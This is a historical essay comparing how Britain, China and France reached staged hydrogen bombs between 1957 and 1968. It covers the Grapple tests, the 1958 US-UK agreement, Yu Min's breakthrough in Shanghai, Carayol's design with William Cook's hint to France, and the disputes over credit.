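The government announced success before it knew the test's true yield. *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy*, Geoffrey Chapman's article for the London defence institute RUSI, draws on official papers to trace what happened. The first estimate for Short Granite was half a megaton, and on 17 May the Minister of Supply, Aubrey Jones, told the press that the yield was in the megaton range. Three days later London learned that the true figure was nearer 0.3 megatons. Jones advised the Prime Minister, by then Harold Macmillan, that there could be "no question of our going back in public" on the statement. The government kept the yield secret until 1993.

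At the end of May Britain invited journalists to watch Orange Herald, and the *Manchester Guardian* reported a second British H-bomb test. Dombey and Grove concluded that the whole 1957 series had been a bluff, and that Britain did not test a real hydrogen bomb until April 1958. Norris largely agreed. They were working from obituaries, memoirs and a few American documents, and papers released since show they were wrong about the staged bombs. Short Granite was a weak bomb, but most of its energy came from the staged process. Penney blamed part of the shortfall on "one stupid mistake". The false announcement probably did not deceive the Americans. Herbert York watched the test as an official observer and judged from the size of the fireball that it had yielded less than half a megaton.

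After Purple Granite, Cook told the task force commander that they would have to do it all again before a test ban came into force. The Minister of Defence, Duncan Sandys, wondered whether it was worth the money, since the large fission bomb met most military needs. Cook replied that such bombs used too much expensive fissile material and could never go beyond about a megaton. Sandys was not convinced but let him continue. The theoreticians then revised and simplified the design, and Grapple X gave nearly twice the yield they had predicted. Grapple Y, five months later, came close to its predicted yield, which is better evidence that they understood the design.

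The spring failures suggest that the general idea was only part of what Britain had been missing. Aldermaston had a two-stage design on paper by April 1956, but it got a good result only after another nineteen months and two disappointing tests. Computing power was part of the difficulty. To finish the Grapple X calculations in time, the laboratory had to give them priority on its new IBM 704. American law, which kept the weapon's design from Britain, did not stop it from importing this computer.

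Secrecy did not stop Britain, but a test ban might have. If one had come into force in the summer of 1957, Aldermaston would have had two weak staged bombs, a costly fission weapon and no way to find out whether its corrections worked. This lends some support to Vannevar Bush's 1952 argument for a test ban. The three nuclear powers agreed to suspend tests only from 31 October 1958, after Britain had finished the tests it needed.

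### The agreement of 1958

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Macmillan saw his chance and wrote to Eisenhower within a week, proposing that their countries pool their efforts. When they met in Washington later that month, Eisenhower agreed to seek a change in the law. In January 1958 he told Congress that it was "wasteful" for allies to spend talent and money on problems their friends had already solved.

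That meeting took place two weeks before Grapple X, when Britain had only its partial successes of the spring to show. Sputnik and the wish to repair relations after the Suez crisis of 1956 must therefore have influenced the President's decision to give up the control a good deal. British progress had more effect on how much the Americans would share than on that decision.

In late 1957 American and British weapon scientists met so that the Americans could find out what the British had done. The Americans could listen but not reveal anything, and Carson Mark, the head of theory at Los Alamos, recalled that a general sat in to make sure they didn't. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, asked only what the British device weighed and what it looked like from the outside. He then quickly called a recess, because the British were plainly describing what Teller and Ulam had found. "And they'd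 invented it too", he said later, adding that nobody ever learned whether there had been a leak.

Eisenhower signed the amended Act on 2 July 1958. It gave special rights to any ally that had already made substantial progress with nuclear weapons, and only Britain had. Dombey and Grove believe that without a staged design to show, Britain would have received information only on fission weapons. They cannot prove it, but the wording of the law makes it likely.

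The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. In Washington at the end of August, each side described the weapons it had and those it was planning. In mid-September, in Albuquerque, New Mexico, the Americans handed over blueprints, including some for hydrogen bombs. In reports that Norris obtained after they were declassified, the Atomic Energy Commission judged that British staged devices matched what the United States had known in 1954 or 1955, and that in one other area the British were level with the Americans of 1956 or slightly ahead. It also found that the British had made little effort to guard against accidental explosions, but that some of their advances were new to the Americans, who expected to benefit from them. Macmillan noted with pleasure that the information "was not all on one side".

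Britain soon stopped relying on its own design. The first staged bomb that the Royal Air Force put into service, in 1961, was a version of an American one. The United States has also supplied the missiles for British submarines since the 1960s, first Polaris and then Trident (Burr, *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles*). By 2004 the two governments were preparing to renew the Mutual Defence Agreement for another ten years. *US-UK nuclear weapons collaboration under the Mutual Defence Agreement* (Chamberlain, Butler and Andrews, 2004) lists classified information, advanced technology, and materials including plutonium and enriched uranium among the things it covers. In 2002 alone, 313 people from Aldermaston visited the United States under the agreement.

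Dombey and Grove find this ironic, because Britain had wanted the bomb partly to influence American policy but ended up giving the United States a good deal of power over British policy. The United States also gained a new control in place of the old one, since Britain could not pass on anything of American origin without American consent. After September 1958 it was hard to say which parts of Britain's knowledge were purely British. That made an open exchange with France very difficult, though Cook would later give the French a hint.

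## China, 1960 to 1967: the fastest programme, under the tightest isolation

Like Britain, China lost the help of a nuclear partner before it had built a bomb. On 15 October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to supply a prototype atomic bomb and the related technical papers. In June 1959, while many of China's main nuclear plants were still under construction, Moscow wrote that it would supply neither. Eight years later a Chinese bomber dropped a 3.3-megaton hydrogen bomb over the Xinjiang desert. China had moved from its first fission bomb to a staged hydrogen bomb faster than any other country has.

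*The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) gives a detailed account of how this happened. Hui Zhang, a Harvard physicist, pieced the story together from Chinese memoirs, biographies, official histories and blogs. The details below come from his account unless another source is cited.

### The Soviet promise and its withdrawal

The 1957 accord also promised China a sample of a layer-cake bomb. The Soviet Union had tested its staged bomb two years earlier, so it was offering its ally a type of weapon its own designers had moved beyond. Liu Jie, who had taken part in the negotiations and later ran the ministry in charge of the nuclear industry, understood that the layer cake was not a true hydrogen bomb. He asked the leader of the visiting Soviet experts how the two differed, but none of the answers satisfied him. He concluded that the Soviet Union would never share the hydrogen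 bomb and that China had to start on the theory before it had built its first atomic bomb.

Historians give several reasons why Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, broke his promise. Shen and Xia's *Between aid and restriction* stresses the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, which unnerved the Russians. Zhao's *The Bomb is Back* (2026) points to Mao Zedong's willingness to contemplate a nuclear war that killed half of humanity, provided socialism won. The Chinese remembered the withdrawal as a betrayal. They named their first atomic bomb 596, after the year and month of the letter, and their weapon scientists wore the number on their shoulder patches.

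All the Soviet specialists had left China by August 1960. Soviet advisers had been helping to plan its factories for nuclear materials and weapons since early 1957, according to *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* (Reed, 2008). Soviet leaders and scientists later said that their help had saved China at least 15 years, but the essay *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects that figure. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, argues in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) that the break helped China, because the programme would probably not have succeeded if it had kept relying on Moscow. He may be right about the effect on morale and self-reliance, but Soviet aid could still have laid the foundation of the industry, as Shen and Xia judge, because the Soviet Union helped with the plants before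 it cut China off from weapon designs.

China was by then cut off from both sides in the Cold War. It had sent nobody to the large Geneva conferences of 1955 and 1958, where thousands of scientists shared civilian nuclear research, and had little scientific contact with the West. Hecker describes one of the few exceptions. Qian Sanqiang, a leader of the nuclear programme who had taken his doctorate in Paris, nominated a young physicist, Yang Fujia, for a fellowship in Copenhagen from 1963 to 1965. Yang worked there in the same group as an American who later joined the Theory Division at Los Alamos. Nothing suggests that they discussed weapons.

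### Two wrong designs

Liu took his idea of an early start to Qian, who was his deputy minister and the director of the Institute of Atomic Energy. Qian did not want to distract the weapons laboratory, then called the Ninth Institute, from its work on the atomic bomb, so in December 1960 his own institute set up a separate group to study hydrogen bomb theory. Yu Min, a 34-year-old nuclear theorist, joined in January 1961, and the group eventually grew to nearly 40 people.

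Yu had never studied abroad. Beijing Institute of Technology's *中国氢弹之父于敏* ("Yu Min, father of China's hydrogen bomb", 2023), a newspaper profile, says visiting Japanese physicists called him China's "home-grown expert number one" in 1957. The government kept his name secret until 1988. He always rejected the title "father of the hydrogen bomb", and said late in life that one of his two regrets was never having had the chance to train abroad.

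The Ninth Institute finished a preliminary design for the atomic bomb in March 1963 and moved some of its theoreticians to the hydrogen bomb. Peng Huanwu, who had studied in Britain, led them, and they started from the Soviet layer cake model. Their copy lacked some data, so Peng had to fill the gaps. After about a year they concluded that the model could not lead to a hydrogen bomb.

With no design to follow, a team from the laboratory got special permission to borrow foreign newspapers from the Beijing library, including every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945. After reading them all, the team had found one useful sentence, in an American paper, which mentioned "Edward Teller's brilliant idea that led to the creation of hydrogen bomb" but did not say what the idea was. Zhou Guangzhao, a deputy head of the theoretical division, learned a little more from magazine photographs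 of nuclear missiles. The shape of the weapons did not fit a layer-cake design, so he argued that the hydrogen bomb must work on a different principle.

Other conclusions the Chinese drew from foreign material were wrong. In July 1965 the ministry reported to the leadership that other countries' breakthroughs seemed to have begun with tests of a type of large bomb that was in fact the layer cake, and it proposed to do the same. American secrecy had not hidden that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but it left the Chinese guessing how anyone had built one.

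In January 1965 the ministry merged Yu's group into the weapons laboratory's theoretical division, and in February it set a target of 1968 for testing a one-megaton warhead that a missile could carry. The combined team spent the next five months on two designs. One was a model Yu had brought with him that resembled Teller's classical Super. Simulations showed that it could not work, as Ulam had concluded about the original about fifteen years earlier. The other was the layer cake again, despite Peng's verdict of the year before, and it also fell far short of the target. In July the leaders gave up on reaching the target in one step and decided to build a large layer-cake bomb for aircraft first and a true hydrogen bomb for missiles later.

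### A hundred days in Shanghai

In late September 1965 Yu and more than 50 colleagues went to Shanghai to calculate the large layer-cake bomb on a J501 computer. They worked in shifts around the clock for nearly a hundred days. The machine was unstable, so the physicists checked its results by hand. Most of the younger members were new to the subject, so Yu gave them two weeks of lectures. While preparing and giving the lectures, he worked out why the layer cake would always fall short of expectations.

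One day a programmer entered one of the quantities wrongly, and the computer calculated a yield of three megatons, far more than anyone had seen. People in the room shouted that they had found a new world, and Yu hurried in to see it. The result was meaningless as a design, but several of those present recalled that the mistake had shown them where to look.

Yu's superiors had sent him to improve the layer cake, but he was more interested in the general problem. On the evening of Friday 29 October he went for a walk with a group leader, Cai Shaohui, and explained why he thought the whole arrangement of the layer cake was wrong and what might replace it. Cai suggested starting at once. They ran the first calculations on 1 November, and the results were as Yu expected. On 5 November he presented the staged design to the group. Part of the team moved to the new principle while the rest carried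 on with the layer cake.

Deng Jiaxian, the head of the theoretical division, flew to Shanghai in late November and approved the idea. On 9 and 10 December, Yu described it at a planning meeting at the weapons base in Qinghai, in the remote west. At the meeting, Liu Xiyao, the deputy minister, chose the staged design as the main line of work and the large layer cake as the backup.

As in the Soviet Union, knowing that another country had a hydrogen bomb gave the physicists a reason to keep looking, but they found a workable design only after ruling out the ones they started with.

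### The tests, and which one was first

The meeting in Qinghai planned three tests. A layer-cake bomb would check calculations that rested on foreign data, a staged bomb of reduced power would test the principle, and a full-scale staged bomb would follow. In the table, a kiloton is the explosive power of a thousand tons of TNT.

| Date | Device | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 1964 | First fission bomb | 22 kilotons |
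| 9 May 1966 | Layer-cake bomb | about 220 kilotons |
| 28 December 1966 | Staged bomb at reduced power | 122 kilotons |
| 17 June 1967 | Full-scale staged bomb | 3.3 megatons |

Western writers, including Hecker, usually treat the June 1967 test as China's first hydrogen bomb. Caixin Global's *China’s ‘Father of the H-Bomb’ Dies at 93* (2019), a Chinese obituary of Yu, does the same. Zhang and many Chinese experts prefer December 1966, because the device tested then had everything that makes a hydrogen bomb except the explosive power. The interval from China's first fission bomb is two years and eight months if the June 1967 date is used, and two years and two months if the December 1966 date is used. The Beijing Institute of Technology profile gives both. Reed writes that China had "entered the thermonuclear world" even earlier, with the layer cake of May 1966, which is as loose as the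 former practice of dating the first Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953.

The December test did not meet the ministry's own definition of a hydrogen bomb, set in February 1965, which required a yield of more than a megaton. But that was a military requirement. The designers had deliberately limited the yield to reduce contamination from an explosion so close to the ground, and the result was somewhat higher than they had calculated. Britain's Short Granite was more than twice as powerful as the December test but fell well short of its target. December 1966 is the better date for when China mastered the principle, though June 1967 is better for comparing China with countries that went straight to a large bomb.

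The designers still got some things wrong after June 1967. Reed's list of tests, which draws on what Chinese scientists told American visitors, includes an apparent hydrogen bomb failure that December. The next large bomb worked a year later.

### Where the speed came from

Reed counts 32 months from China's first fission test to its full-scale hydrogen bomb, compared with 62 for Britain, 75 for the Soviet Union, 86 for the United States and 103 for France. China conducted only three other nuclear tests between its first bomb and its first staged one, whereas Britain fired nine fission devices before Grapple.

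However, this interval depends a good deal on when a country began to think about the hydrogen bomb. China set up its theory group almost four years before it had an atomic bomb, so it had done much of the search before the interval began. The search took nearly five years, from December 1960 to Yu's calculations of November 1965. Britain had a two-stage design on paper less than two years after the Cabinet's decision, although somebody may have told Penney about the two stages.

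The Chinese took a little over nineteen months to get from the Shanghai calculations to the test of June 1967. The Americans, the Russians and the British had each taken about as long, nineteen or twenty months, over the same step. Most of China's record therefore comes from Liu and Qian's decision to run the two programmes in parallel. Tsinghua University Press' *钱三强*, a biography of Qian, likewise credits the early research at his institute.

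Political priority kept the work moving. About two weeks after the first atomic test, Premier Zhou Enlai asked Liu Jie when the hydrogen bomb would be ready. Liu said three to five years, and Zhou answered that five was too many. Mao soon made it known that even three was too slow. From 1965 Liu Xiyao visited the theoreticians every week. China was poor, but it could build the bomb because its rulers were prepared to fund the programme despite the hardship this imposed. Zhao writes that lavish spending on it continued through the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, when at least 30 million people starved, and that its scientists earned several times as much as other physicists.

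The backup plan protected the programme against failure and also saved time. When the December 1966 test succeeded, the laboratory dropped the large layer cake and reused as many of its finished parts as it could, including the outer casing, in the full-scale staged bomb.

Rivalry with France cut the last few months from the schedule. The leaders had set the full-scale test for 1 October 1967. In January, Peng guessed that the French might test a hydrogen bomb that year, and the laboratory moved its date forward to 1 July. "Being ahead of France" became a slogan. The French did not test one until August 1968. De Gaulle also disliked the prospect of China testing one first.

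The slogan also helped to hold the laboratory together. Mao had launched the Cultural Revolution in May 1966, and by early 1967 it was splitting the theoretical division. The worst came after the hydrogen bomb, so Reed is only partly right to present the bomb as an achievement in spite of laboratories torn apart by the upheaval. Zhao reports that between 1969 and 1971 political campaigners persecuted about 90 per cent of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians at the nuclear facilities. Yu thought the timing had been close, and that the breakthrough might have come to nothing if Liu Xiyao had hesitated in December 1965.

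### Possible help from outside

The programme certainly received one piece of foreign information, the Soviet layer-cake model. Nobody has established how Peng got it. Zhang suggests it may have come through the 1957 accord or from Soviet experts who helped design a fuel plant in 1958. The model gave the Chinese a starting point and probably some useful practice, but it occupied many of their theoreticians until the autumn of 1965. They found the staged design when Yu turned away from the layer cake.

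Britain released Klaus Fuchs from prison on 23 June 1959, within days of the Soviet letter to Beijing, and he moved to East Germany. Reed claims that Qian visited him there in July and that Fuchs gave him a full tutorial on the Nagasaki bomb. Reed adds that "in all likelihood" Fuchs also passed on his thoughts about the hydrogen bomb. Reed wrote a book on the subject, *The Nuclear Express*, with Danny Stillman, a former head of technical intelligence at Los Alamos who had toured the Chinese laboratories in 1990.

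The evidence for the tutorial is thin. Reed cites a blog and a Los Alamos colleague of Stillman's, who told Stillman in 2006 that he had read about the meeting in an unclassified publication. Reed does not name the publication. The part about the hydrogen bomb is Reed's own inference. The book also claims that a spy at Los Alamos gave Moscow the hydrogen bomb. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reports that historians found this claim sketchy but worth investigating.

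Even if the meeting took place and Fuchs told Qian everything he knew, his knowledge of the hydrogen bomb dated from 1946 and had not given the Soviet Union the staged design. Zhang calls the Chinese success a breakthrough "without foreign help", but he allows in a note that Fuchs may have influenced the first model Yu worked on, which resembled the classical Super. If so, Fuchs sent a second country after the same failed design. It is also hard to see why a laboratory that had the staged design would have gone through twenty years of the *New York Times*. Qian could have kept what he heard to himself, as Beria kept Fuchs's papers from Tamm, but then it would not have helped Yu. A tutorial on the Nagasaki bomb might have helped China's atomic bomb programme much more.

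Reed also writes that Yu is "generally thought" to have had help from foreign intelligence and readings from other countries' tests, but he gives no source. China could in principle have learned something from debris, but the three powers that had the staged design stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1963, and no published document shows a Chinese analysis of debris from their tests. Reed's mention of Western publications and Western training is better supported. Qian and Peng had both studied in Europe, where they learned physics that any good student could learn.

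Hecker takes the opposite view of the programme as a whole. He calls it "primarily an indigenous effort", though it also used legal and illicit foreign acquisitions, and argues that Americans who attribute it to theft underestimate Chinese science. His judgement deserves weight because he has visited China some 40 times since 1994 and knew several of the people involved. But he does not discuss Fuchs, and most of what he says about espionage concerns warheads of the 1980s and 1990s. Congress also later accused Los Alamos of losing secrets to China during years when he ran it, so he has his own reasons to doubt the stories of theft.

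The Chinese evidence has a similar weakness. Former members of the programme began to publish their recollections in the 1990s (Arms Control Association, *September 2026 Books of Note*, 2026). Since the end of that decade, the state has presented its weapon scientists as models of patriotic self-reliance. Cai published his account of the evening walk in 2006, more than forty years later. Other details come from a volume for Yu's eightieth birthday and a collection of memoirs published in 2017. Outsiders cannot check any of these accounts against the laboratory's own papers, and a veteran who knew of a foreign source would have had good reason to leave it out.

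Still, the veterans include unflattering details that the official story doesn't require. They admit that they began with a Soviet model, returned to it after their own colleague had rejected it, and took a hint from a typing mistake. If they had wanted to hide a stolen design, they could have invented a much shorter and more heroic search. On the present evidence, Yu and his colleagues probably found the staged principle themselves, knowing that three other countries had already done so.

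## France, 1960 to 1968: an answer found and then overlooked

France tested its first fission bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960 and took another eight and a half years to build a hydrogen bomb, longer than any of the other countries. Almost everyone had expected it to follow soon after the first test, because three countries had already built one and French physicists had been pioneers in the field. In May 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie and three colleagues had secretly registered patents, including the first on a chain reaction in uranium.

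*The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) gives the fullest account of the delay. It rests largely on the memories of Pierre Billaud, who coordinated the preparation of the first French atomic bomb and directed Limeil, the weapons design centre south-east of Paris, from 1962 to 1966. He lost that post during the events he describes and later fought over the credit, so his judgements should be read with some care. Limeil belonged to the military applications directorate of the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA). The directorate's official history, CEA (2025), covers the same years more briefly.

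### Other weapons first

The directorate wanted to start on the hydrogen bomb straight after the 1960 test, but the Defence Ministry controlled the money and turned down every request. The war in Algeria was expensive, and the armed forces feared that nuclear research would take money from their conventional weapons. They wanted warheads for a bomber first, then for missiles on submarines and on land, and they thought fission bombs would be enough for all of these. When planning for the submarines began in 1961, the directorate proposed a hydrogen bomb. According to CEA, the armed forces chose a strengthened fission weapon because it seemed easier to get. President de Gaulle confirmed the choice in 1963.

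At that stage de Gaulle was in no hurry. In July 1962 a minister mentioned 1970 as a possible date for a hydrogen bomb test. De Gaulle told Alain Peyrefitte, his information secretary, that he would like it sooner, but that "these types of things take a lot of time".

China's first atomic bomb, in 1964, changed de Gaulle's mind. It used enriched uranium, which CEA reports he took as a sign that the Chinese would move quickly to the hydrogen bomb. France's own plant at Pierrelatte did not produce its first ingot of highly enriched uranium until 1967, so a shortage of fissile material may also have delayed France, although Billaud and Journé attribute the delay to the ministry's reluctance and the competing weapons.

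On 10 January 1966 de Gaulle told Peyrefitte, by then the minister for research and atomic matters, to find out why there was still no hydrogen bomb. He wanted a test by "1968 at the latest", before he left office, because he was sure that his successors would give in to protests and stop at the fission bomb. Even his prime minister, Georges Pompidou, told Peyrefitte that September that France would stop at whatever level it had reached by 1970, and added, "What does it matter anyway?" Despite the president's deadline, the Defence Ministry did not change its attitude, and the laboratory's budget still contained no money for hydrogen bomb research.

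### What Limeil knew

The physicists at Limeil had started with several advantages over the Americans of the late 1940s. They knew that hydrogen bombs worked, they understood the nuclear reactions, and they had powerful American computers. They also knew the rough size and weight of the American weapons at NATO bases in Europe from tips and from magazines such as *Aviation Week*. But Billaud recalls that this information was too cryptic to use. They worked on single-stage designs, as Soviet and Chinese physicists had, and got poor results. In 1965 nobody there was thinking of putting fission and fusion in separate stages.

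France had little help from abroad. In early 1958 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission let a secret French mission visit the Nevada test site, where it learned how to measure a test but nothing about bomb design. France also had no means of analysing debris from other countries' tests. Billaud regretted this because he thought the French would have learned something useful from the Chinese tests. The Americans, the British and the Soviets did study French debris, and they could see that France was making no real progress.

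To widen the search, Billaud held regular meetings during 1965 with scientists from outside the directorate, but most were busy or new to the subject and only listened politely. In June the head of the fusion branch demanded all the centre's computing power to write a new program, convinced that this was the only way to solve the problem. Billaud thought they needed an idea instead, so he replaced the branch head with a young physicist, Luc Dagens. Late that year Billaud himself came up with part of an answer, about the conditions in which the fusion fuel would burn well. Dagens and the others did not believe it, and he let it drop.

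De Gaulle came to Limeil on 27 January 1966. Billaud told him that a finished weapon would take at least four years, and he would not promise a date for a test. In the car back to Paris, de Gaulle asked whether it was not possible to hire capable people.

Two months later Jacques Robert, the head of the directorate, yielded to pressure from Peyrefitte and told Billaud that he should leave Limeil. Limeil's new director, Jean Berger, was an expert on shock waves with little or no background in nuclear physics. In the spring of 1967 Robert also had to dismiss his head of research, whose replacement, Jean Viard, came from a field similar to Berger's. Peyrefitte also set up a secret monthly committee of the commission's directors, who had to answer questions about work they barely knew, and their vague answers made him more suspicious.

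Billaud argues that nobody makes a discovery under threat, and that the dismissals destroyed the trust that had let people share ideas. He was the first to be dismissed, which probably influenced his view. The staged idea came within fifteen months of de Gaulle's demand, after years in which the government had not asked for it, so the demand may well have helped. The dismissals are harder to defend, because they left research to people who were poorly placed to judge a new design when one appeared.

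### Carayol's note

In January 1967 Billaud, now a technical adviser in Paris, set out his neglected idea in a long report and argued that Dagens was going in the wrong direction. The report did not solve the whole problem, but it got people at Limeil talking across departments, often in small groups at a blackboard. Joseph Crozier, an engineer, then noticed something odd in some computer results, much as the physicists in Shanghai had. His colleague Bernard Lemaire worked out the cause, and Michel Carayol, an armaments engineer in his early thirties, saw how to build a weapon around it. In early April Carayol described a staged bomb in a short note.

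Carayol was a reserved man who did not draw attention to his results. He described the design in a terse note, with little explanation and no comment on its importance. He left the note unclassified, though under the American Atomic Energy Act the design would have been restricted data from the moment he thought of it.

Some of the people who saw the design liked it. Dagens told Billaud "It must work!" but carried on with two designs of his own. Robert's deputy, Paul Bonnet, strongly favoured it but did not push for it openly. Billaud found it exotic and did not react well, which he says he greatly regrets. He adds that he would certainly have asked for more work on it if he had still been in charge. That is possible, since a director, unlike an adviser, has to decide what to do with such a note, but the design had not convinced him when he saw it.

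Nobody reported a breakthrough to the directorate's leaders or the minister. Viard spent five months getting to know the programme, then called together the twenty or so people who had worked on the hydrogen bomb. They met on 4 and 5 September at Valduc, the directorate's centre in Burgundy. Gilbert Besson presented the design of his colleague Carayol, who was on holiday. Billaud remembers a dull meeting with no disagreements or debate. At the end Viard scheduled three tests for the summer of 1968, two of Dagens's designs and one of Carayol's.

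### A hint from London

Earlier that year Viard had told Billaud that a British physicist was showing some interest in their work. The physicist was Sir William Cook, who had directed the British hydrogen bomb work at Aldermaston in the 1950s. Cook had approached the French military attaché, André Thoulouze, at several embassy parties in London and hinted at the French programme. He told Thoulouze that the French should look for something simpler. Thoulouze had a friend in the Atomic Energy Commission's information bureau, so he passed the messages there instead of to the French intelligence services.

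On 19 September, two weeks after the Valduc meeting, Thoulouze came to Paris with new information from Cook. Robert heard it with Viard, Bonnet and the head of the information bureau. The information was brief and technical, with no drawings or exact calculations, but Bonnet said at once that it showed Carayol's design was right. Billaud was not there and heard this account from Viard. He thinks that without Carayol's note they would have struggled to understand Cook's information and might have suspected a trick. Instead, the note and Cook's information each made the other more credible.

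Two days later Robert told the senior scientists that the 1968 tests would follow Carayol's design. Bellot, the head of the experimental devices department, took charge of one bomb and Billaud of another. Billaud also prepared a third in case the British had misled them. The directorate kept a list of the twenty-odd people who knew that the information came from abroad, none of them on the minister's staff.

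Billaud and Journé see "almost no doubt" that Cook acted with his government's approval, and that Britain wanted something to bargain with. Britain was trying to join the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union, and de Gaulle opposed its entry. The evidence for this account is slight. Billaud's notes give his source as what participants in the 19 September meeting told him, and he cites no British document. An official approach would also have been risky for Britain, whose 1958 agreement with the United States barred it from passing on American secrets. If there was a bargain, de Gaulle broke it by blocking the British application that November. He does not seem to have asked for the help. Maurice Schumann, who had succeeded Peyrefitte in April, recalled that de Gaulle "almost had a stroke" when he heard about it.

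The directorate exploded Bellot's bomb over Fangataufa atoll in French Polynesia on 24 August 1968. The test, called Canopus, was a complete success. Billaud's bomb worked two weeks later, and the third was not needed. The French had taken eleven months from the meeting of 21 September, or more than sixteen from Carayol's note. The other four countries had each taken nineteen or twenty months to get from a workable design to a successful test.

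### The dispute over credit

On 10 October 1968 Robert Galley, the new minister, gave a lunch for nine people and named Dagens, Carayol and Billaud as the three scientists mainly responsible. One guest was Robert Dautray, whom many people in France later knew as the father of the French hydrogen bomb.

Dautray was a reactor physicist who had graduated first in his class at the École Polytechnique, France's leading engineering school. Peyrefitte had picked him to rescue the programme. He joined the directorate in May 1967 as scientific director, but Viard and the head of the commission gave him no authority over the researchers. Billaud says Dautray wrote nothing in his first months and said nothing at the Valduc meeting. After Cook's hint, the commission secretly made Dautray its only link with the British source, and from October he also kept the minister informed. Billaud believes Dautray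 used this position to present himself as the leader of the research.

Peyrefitte told the story in Dautray's favour in a 1976 book. That version also justified Peyrefitte's own role, since he had found Dautray, who supposedly put things right. Dautray told his own story in *Memoirs* (2007), and his publisher presents him as the only major French scientist to answer de Gaulle's call for nuclear arms. According to Billaud, the book claims outright that Dautray was the father of the bomb.

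If the April date is right, Carayol wrote his note a month before Dautray arrived, so the idea can hardly have been Dautray's. Two other participants support Carayol. Bellot wrote to Billaud that he had no doubt the fundamental idea was Carayol's, and Lemaire gave a similar account in a history he wrote for the directorate in 1993. Dautray, who by then held the commission's highest scientific post, stopped its bulletin from publishing Lemaire's history. Dautray may have done more in the autumn of 1967 than Billaud saw, especially if he stayed in touch with Cook.

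In its official account of the breakthrough, the CEA avoids the quarrel by crediting "physics and laboratory work" and naming nobody, British or French. It also places the solution after the Chinese test of June 1967. That timing is a better fit for the month when the directorate accepted the design than for the month when Carayol wrote it down.

The British part stayed secret until 1996, when the magazine *Le Nouvel Observateur* ran an article with a headline about France stealing the secret of the bomb. Billaud had told the reporter that there was no theft and that the British source had approached the French first. He published his own article that December and named Cook.

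### One or two months

Billaud estimates that Cook's hint saved France one or two months. His main reason is that Viard had already put Carayol's design on the list for 1968. Once the directorate decided to test a device, it appointed a leader and assembled a team. The team's early calculations would have shown that Carayol's design worked and Dagens's did not, and Viard would then have dropped Dagens's design. Those calculations were not done between April and September because nobody had been assigned to do them.

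Billaud has an interest in a low figure, because Carayol's design used the idea that Billaud had been arguing for since 1965. The less the British contributed, the more credit he and his colleagues deserve. A low figure also makes Dautray's dealings with the source look less important. But Billaud chose to name Cook in public, and he admits that he failed to see what Carayol had found.

The estimate still looks optimistic. It assumes that a demoralised laboratory would have chosen quickly between three designs, even though its two-day meeting at Valduc had just passed without debate. Billaud himself suspects that without the hint the laboratory would have tested the principle at reduced power before firing a full-scale bomb. He thinks both tests could have followed quickly, but that leaves little time to recover from a disappointing first result, and the British had needed two attempts before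 they succeeded.

British help may also have continued after September. Billaud says he and Bellot received no outside information while designing their bombs. But after the devices had reached Polynesia, Viard ordered them to add an extra part and gave no explanation. Billaud later concluded that the part had made no difference, at least to his own bomb.

Even a short delay could have mattered a good deal. A test that slipped by a month or two might still have taken place in late 1968, but a longer delay would have pushed it into 1969, when France held no nuclear tests. CEA says the government cancelled that year's tests to save money. De Gaulle resigned that April, and his successor was Pompidou, who had wondered why the hydrogen bomb mattered. The government might have found the money if the weapon had still been unproven, so nobody can say that the hint saved the French bomb. But the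 hint's value depended on the timing of the tests as well as on how much work it spared the physicists.

### Recognising the right idea

The French had good reason to choose Carayol's design without any help. They knew roughly how large American hydrogen bombs were, and his design was consistent with that size. Dagens's designs were so bulky that Billaud could not imagine turning them into weapons. Zhou Guangzhao had reasoned in the same way from photographs of foreign missiles. The French at Limeil had the same kind of evidence for five months, but it did not settle which design to choose.

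Billaud and Journé see this as a common problem in collective research. A good idea has little influence when first proposed, because colleagues have their own projects and the author may be too modest to insist. People who already know the answer can easily recognise it. Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos had quickly recognised the Teller–Ulam design when British scientists described their own bomb, and Cook could judge the French work in the same way.

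The French knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but not which of their designs would work. Choosing one took judgement, and in 1967 the directorate had too few people who could supply it. Cook's confirmation settled the choice instead. It mattered even though the idea was French, because within two days it made a neglected note the basis of the whole programme.

Such help is also hard for a government to prevent, because a person can confirm a rival's idea without handing over a blueprint. Cook could begin with a few remarks to an attaché at a party.

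## How independent the four were, and how much time secrecy bought

France tested its first fission bomb more than four years before China did, but it tested its first staged bomb twenty months after China and almost sixteen years after Mike. The number of years a country lagged behind the United States is therefore a poor measure of how well American secrecy worked.

### Counting the years

The table uses each country's first successful staged test and rounds to the nearest month.

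| Country | First fission test | First successful staged test | Interval | Lag behind Mike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7 years 3 months | – |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | 3 years 1 month |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | 5 years |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 28 December 1966 | 2 years 2 months | 14 years 2 months |
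| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | 15 years 10 months |

The figures change considerably if different tests are counted. Counting the layer-cake test of August 1953 shortens the Soviet interval to just under four years and the lag to nine months. *Britain Goes Nuclear* and the table both use Britain's November 1957 test, but the interval is four years and seven months if it ends with the weak staged bomb of May 1957. China's interval rises to two years and eight months if it ends with the full-scale test of June 1967.

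Billaud and Journé mix these rules when they ask why France took so long. They count four years for the Soviet Union, the time to its layer cake, but they count China's time to the full-scale staged bomb and ignore the Chinese layer cake of May 1966. If we count to the staged bomb for every country, France still took the longest, but only about two years longer than the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union, Britain and China each took less time than the United States to get from a first fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb. If secrecy had been the main obstacle, we would expect the United States to have been the fastest, since no other country was keeping a design secret from it. The later programmes had better computers, and their scientists knew that the weapon could work.

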